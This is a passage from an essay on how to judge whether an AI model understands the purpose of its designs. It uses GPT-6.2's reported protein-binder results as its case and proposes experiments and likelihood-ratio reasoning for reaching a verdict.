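| A human inventor who can sign an oath | None | No match |
| Nothing | Repeating the job with a changed purpose | No match |

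Agreement between a model's behaviour and its activations is only loosely like a witness's corroboration, because both come from the same system, while the colleague who witnessed Jinek's notebook page was a separate person. A habit from training could affect both the model's answers and its activations, so they might agree and both mislead. Their agreement is still useful evidence, because a model that only talks well about its design would probably not change the design in the right way when its activations are steered. A log kept by someone other than the developer is closer to a witness's signature.

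For the last row, an investigator has an advantage over a court because she can start a new conversation and give the model the same job for a slightly different use.

### The GPT-6 proteins

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, is a good case to examine because a general-purpose language model did part of the job and specialised biology models did the rest. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. OpenAI wanted small proteins that would stick to a chosen spot on a larger protein, the target. Drug developers look for such proteins, called binders, because one stuck in the right place can block a harmful signal.

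*GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) describes how researchers gave the model GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five targets and marked where the new proteins should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed the proteins' shapes. The specialised model SolubleMPNN then chose the amino acids, and other specialised models helped select candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of these proteins and found signs of binding in 35, or 10.9 per cent.

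Of the 35 designs that bound, 18 bound IL-17A, which promotes inflammation. Eight bound VEGF-A, which makes blood vessels grow, and five bound PD-L1, which some cancer cells use to evade the immune system. Three bound IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells, and one bound TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. A single hit is weak evidence. If each target had 64 designs and the test wrongly reported binding one time in 100 (both numbers are invented), 64 designs that didn't bind would produce at least one false hit nearly half the time.

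In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 itself chose the amino acids for binders whose shapes were already known. Its sequences bound the target MDM2 in 75 of 88 cases, VEGF-A in 26 of 42, and PD-1 in 8 of 59. It also redesigned parts of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 versions bound their target, IL-4Rα.

The purpose in question is for a protein to bind at the marked spot. OpenAI has not yet tested whether any of the proteins does something useful once attached, such as killing cancer cells.

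### What the published results answer

The first explanation to consider is search. A random chain of amino acids hardly ever sticks to a chosen spot, so blind luck doesn't explain 35 binders, but the specialised models might explain many of them. SolubleMPNN may have made working proteins out of mediocre shapes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, names two more specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, that filtered the candidates before Onava made any. As a baseline, an investigator needs the hit rate of these same tools when a crude program supplies the shapes. Faisal gives neither that figure nor the number of candidates the filters rejected, so the investigator would have to ask OpenAI for both.

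Hit rates from other projects are a poor basis for judging whether GPT-6.2 understands the purpose of its designs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical today. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reached 19 per cent in 2023 on five targets that included IL-7Rα. OpenAI rightly replies that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding. But even a perfect comparison would be little evidence of understanding. RFdiffusion designs good shapes, yet hardly anyone would conclude that it knows what a binder is for, so a similar hit rate cannot show that GPT-6.2 does.

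Anthropic's project had a higher hit rate but is weaker evidence that a model understands protein shapes. Specialised models generated its candidates, whereas GPT-6.2 wrote the code that made its own shapes. Anthropic's model, Claude, produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, and Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that tested the designs, counted 354 binders among 1,320. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, attributes this result to Claude's skill at running RFdiffusion3 and other specialised models. Claude also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens in which experts explained how to run such a project. Horsman thinks a model in this role can understand the objective, and perhaps Claude did.

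The best evidence of conception comes from the IL-7Rα work. By 凤凰网's account, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction, which is the right order for a plan. The proposal would count as a definite idea only if it specified particular contacts and the finished protein made them. "Fill the groove with a helix" would be closer to a research plan. The researchers had already marked the site, so the model did not contribute that part of the idea. And because SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids in the first experiment, GPT-6.2 had at most a definite idea of a shape. That falls short of the standard in *Amgen*, because a protein's structure includes its sequence.

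The model may also have reproduced an older design from its training data. RFdiffusion's developers reported their work on IL-7Rα three years earlier, and Faisal mentions OpenAI's warning that memorised public structures may have raised some of the model's benchmark scores. Comparing GPT-6.2's three IL-7Rα binders with published ones would help show whether this happened.

These accounts offer almost no evidence about appreciation. Specialised models helped to choose which proteins to make, and Onava's measurements then identified the binders. An investigator needs GPT-6.2's own ranking of the 322 designs, with reasons, made before the results came in. She should score the ranking separately for each target, because more than half the binders were for IL-17A and a model could beat chance just by putting those designs at the top.

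We have a little more evidence about what the model believes and how it responds to a changed job. Researchers could tell the model in ordinary language how many helices to use or which amino acid on the target to bury, and OpenAI says the model complied almost perfectly. This mainly tests whether a model follows instructions, as an order to use stainless steel for a bracket would.

oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, compared with 0.41 for the older GPT-5.6. Knowing which changes make a protein less stable is part of knowing what its parts do, though a very stable protein may bind nothing. OpenAI's models were much worse than ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best internal model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 scored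 0.93.

OpenAI has the weights, so it could search GPT-6.2's activations for a representation of how the two proteins bind. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 mentions such a search. OpenAI relies on the models' written reasoning and code. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes it as saying that these "suggest" the models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The caution is appropriate, since models' written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer.

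### Experiments that would tell us more

We would probably learn the most by changing the target. Two proteins often bind partly because a positively charged amino acid on one sits opposite a negatively charged one on the other. A researcher could edit the target so that a positive charge at the marked spot becomes negative, then ask for a new design in a fresh conversation without mentioning the edit. A model that understands what the contact is for should put a positive charge opposite the new negative one. If she makes the same edit on the far side of the target instead, the design should stay much the same. GPT-6.2 would have to choose the amino acids itself, as in the second experiment, and she should run each version many times.

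GPT-6.2 might also be following a habit when it designs a protein, like the model that fetched a key when there was no door. Proteins designed to bind to a target often have a water-repelling patch that presses against it. The researcher could ask GPT-6.2 for a small protein that must not bind to anything, and check whether the design still includes such a patch.

Before running any tests, Onava could then ask GPT-6.2 for the three amino acids on which the binding most depends, three nearby that the binding doesn't need, and the reasons for each choice. She can replace them one at a time and measure the binding again. Suppose 15 amino acids touch the target and the binding depends on just three. A random guess would have a 1 in 455 chance of naming all three. A crude rule such as "pick the largest water-repelling ones" would do much better, so the model has to beat the rule. Onava can also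 test the model's reasons. If its explanation is that one amino acid matters because it fills a pocket, replacing it with a slightly smaller one should weaken the binding, and replacing it with one too big for the pocket should ruin it.

To find out how much the specialised models contributed, OpenAI could compare three batches of designs, with Onava making 322 proteins from each. The first would use GPT-6.2's shapes and the usual tools. The second would use the same tools on shapes from a crude program that packs helices against the marked spot. In the third, GPT-6.2 would choose the amino acids and the candidates without help. If the crude shapes produced 30 binders, the tools would explain nearly all of the original result, but if they produced three, GPT-6.2's shapes would explain most of it. A small number of binders from the third batch would be harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 might know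 what a good binder needs but be unable to calculate whether a particular sequence provides it, which is plausible given how badly OpenAI's models predict structures.

Researchers could also ask only for a protein that prevents PD-L1 from switching off immune cells, without marking where it should bind. A model that understood this larger purpose would design one that binds to the part of PD-L1 that immune cells touch, since a protein that bound firmly to the back of PD-L1 might be useless. Scientists have studied PD-L1 so thoroughly that a less familiar target would be a better test.

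### Combining the results

If OpenAI ran some of these experiments, an investigator could combine the results using likelihood ratios. A result's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the model understands, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model does not. All the numbers below are invented.

Before the results arrive, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that GPT-6.2 understood how its protein binds to the target, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then she gets three results.

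| Invented result | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its earlier plan named the right contacts | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| It predicted which amino acids matter | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| It explained the contacts well afterwards | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

She multiplies the starting odds by the three ratios:

(1/4) × 3 × 4 × 1.2 = 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 are a probability of 3.6 / 4.6, or about 78 per cent. The explanation adds little because a model that had copied a binder could explain it almost as well.

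This multiplication is valid only if the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model understands, one result doesn't help to predict another. They are not independent if GPT-6.2 made its prediction in the same conversation as its plan and repeated the contacts from the plan. The first two results then reflect the same fact, and she should count it once. If she keeps only the ratio of 4, the odds are (1/4) × 4 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the probability falls to about 55 per cent. If the results overlap only partly, she should ask how much evidence the prediction adds, given that the model has already written a good plan.

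A failed test also has a ratio. In this example, a model that understands would fail to predict the important amino acids 20 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would fail 80 per cent of the time. Failure would divide the odds by four, and if the other two results were unchanged, the probability that the model understands would be about 18 per cent. An experiment that nobody ran doesn't change the odds. But if a company ran ten experiments and published only the three that went well, an investigator should trust those three less.

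The starting odds also matter a good deal. Someone who began at 1 to 19 would reach only about 43 per cent with the same three results. The ratios are hard to estimate, and the best way is to give the same tests to systems whose workings are better known, such as a crude program, a model trained to copy published binders, and human protein designers. The copying model is especially important because if it also predicts the right amino acids, having learned from papers that listed them, the ratio of 4 is too high.

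### How much proof to ask for

How confident someone should be before saying that an AI system understands the purpose of its output depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly saying yes is as bad as wrongly saying no, any probability over 50 per cent is enough. If wrongly saying yes is four times as bad, the probability should be at least 80 per cent. US courts also vary the standard of proof. Most civil claims need only be more likely than not, some need clear and convincing evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

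The lowest standard of evidence is enough for assigning credit in a scientific paper, because overstating GPT-6.2's part seems about as bad as understating it. Confidence of 78 per cent that the model understood how the protein binds would justify saying so. At 55 per cent, the authors would do better to describe only what the model did.

Trusting the model's judgement can require much more confidence. Suppose a company wants to let GPT-6.2 alter a binder, then give it to patients without a laboratory test. If trusting the model wrongly would be 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the company needs to be at least 95 per cent confident that the model's judgement can be trusted, and it would be wiser to keep the test. By contrast, a company that only wants another batch of binders for similar targets doesn't need to decide whether the model understands their purpose. It can plan on roughly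 one design in nine working.

Liability is more awkward because the law holds people and companies responsible, not models. Suppose a binder harms patients by also sticking to a second protein. The patients' lawyers might argue that GPT-6.2 had recognised the danger and that its user ignored the warning. A log showing that the model's output named the second protein would help them a lot. A probe that found a representation of the danger that never appeared in the output would help them less, since the user could not easily have seen it. Neither finding is a good reason to excuse the people who chose to use the binder.

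A probability also does not show how easily new evidence could change it. If the 78 per cent rests on three small experiments, one more failure that divides the odds by four would reduce it to 47 per cent. When a lot depends on the answer and another experiment would take little time or money, it makes sense to run it before deciding.

### Reaching a verdict

Answering "yes" requires results that copying, habit and the other tools cannot easily explain, but it doesn't require the model's own account. For the binders, crude shapes would mostly have to fail with the same tools, GPT-6.2 would have to identify the important amino acids better than a simple rule does, and its designs would have to change only when an edit affects the grip. If OpenAI also found a feature for the grip, and steering that feature moved the contacts, a representationalist would have good reason to agree that the model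 understands the purpose of its designs.

The answer should be "no" if crude shapes work just as well, if GPT-6.2 does not respond to the changed charge, and if it puts a sticky patch on a protein that must stick to nothing. Before concluding this, the investigator has to make sure that the model could have passed, for example by checking that it can place a positive charge when told to. A "no" about these proteins would not show that the same model fails to understand brackets.

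In many real cases, the answer will probably be that the system understands the purpose in part, which is useful only if the investigator says which part. GPT-6.2 might know which contacts bind its protein to the target but not that binding to similar proteins elsewhere in the body would defeat the purpose. Or it might understand how binding works for familiar targets but fall back on standard shapes for unfamiliar ones.

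"Cannot tell" is the right verdict when important tests are missing, or when the results fit several explanations about equally well. Occasionally more tests won't help, because interpretationists and representationalists would draw different conclusions from the same results. The investigator should then report the results and say which view her verdict depends on.

We cannot tell from the published results on GPT-6 whether the model understood how its proteins bind. The IL-7Rα example gives some reason to think it did, but OpenAI chose that example, and the hit rate doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. Asking which amino acids matter would be a sensible next step, because Onava has already made the 35 binders.
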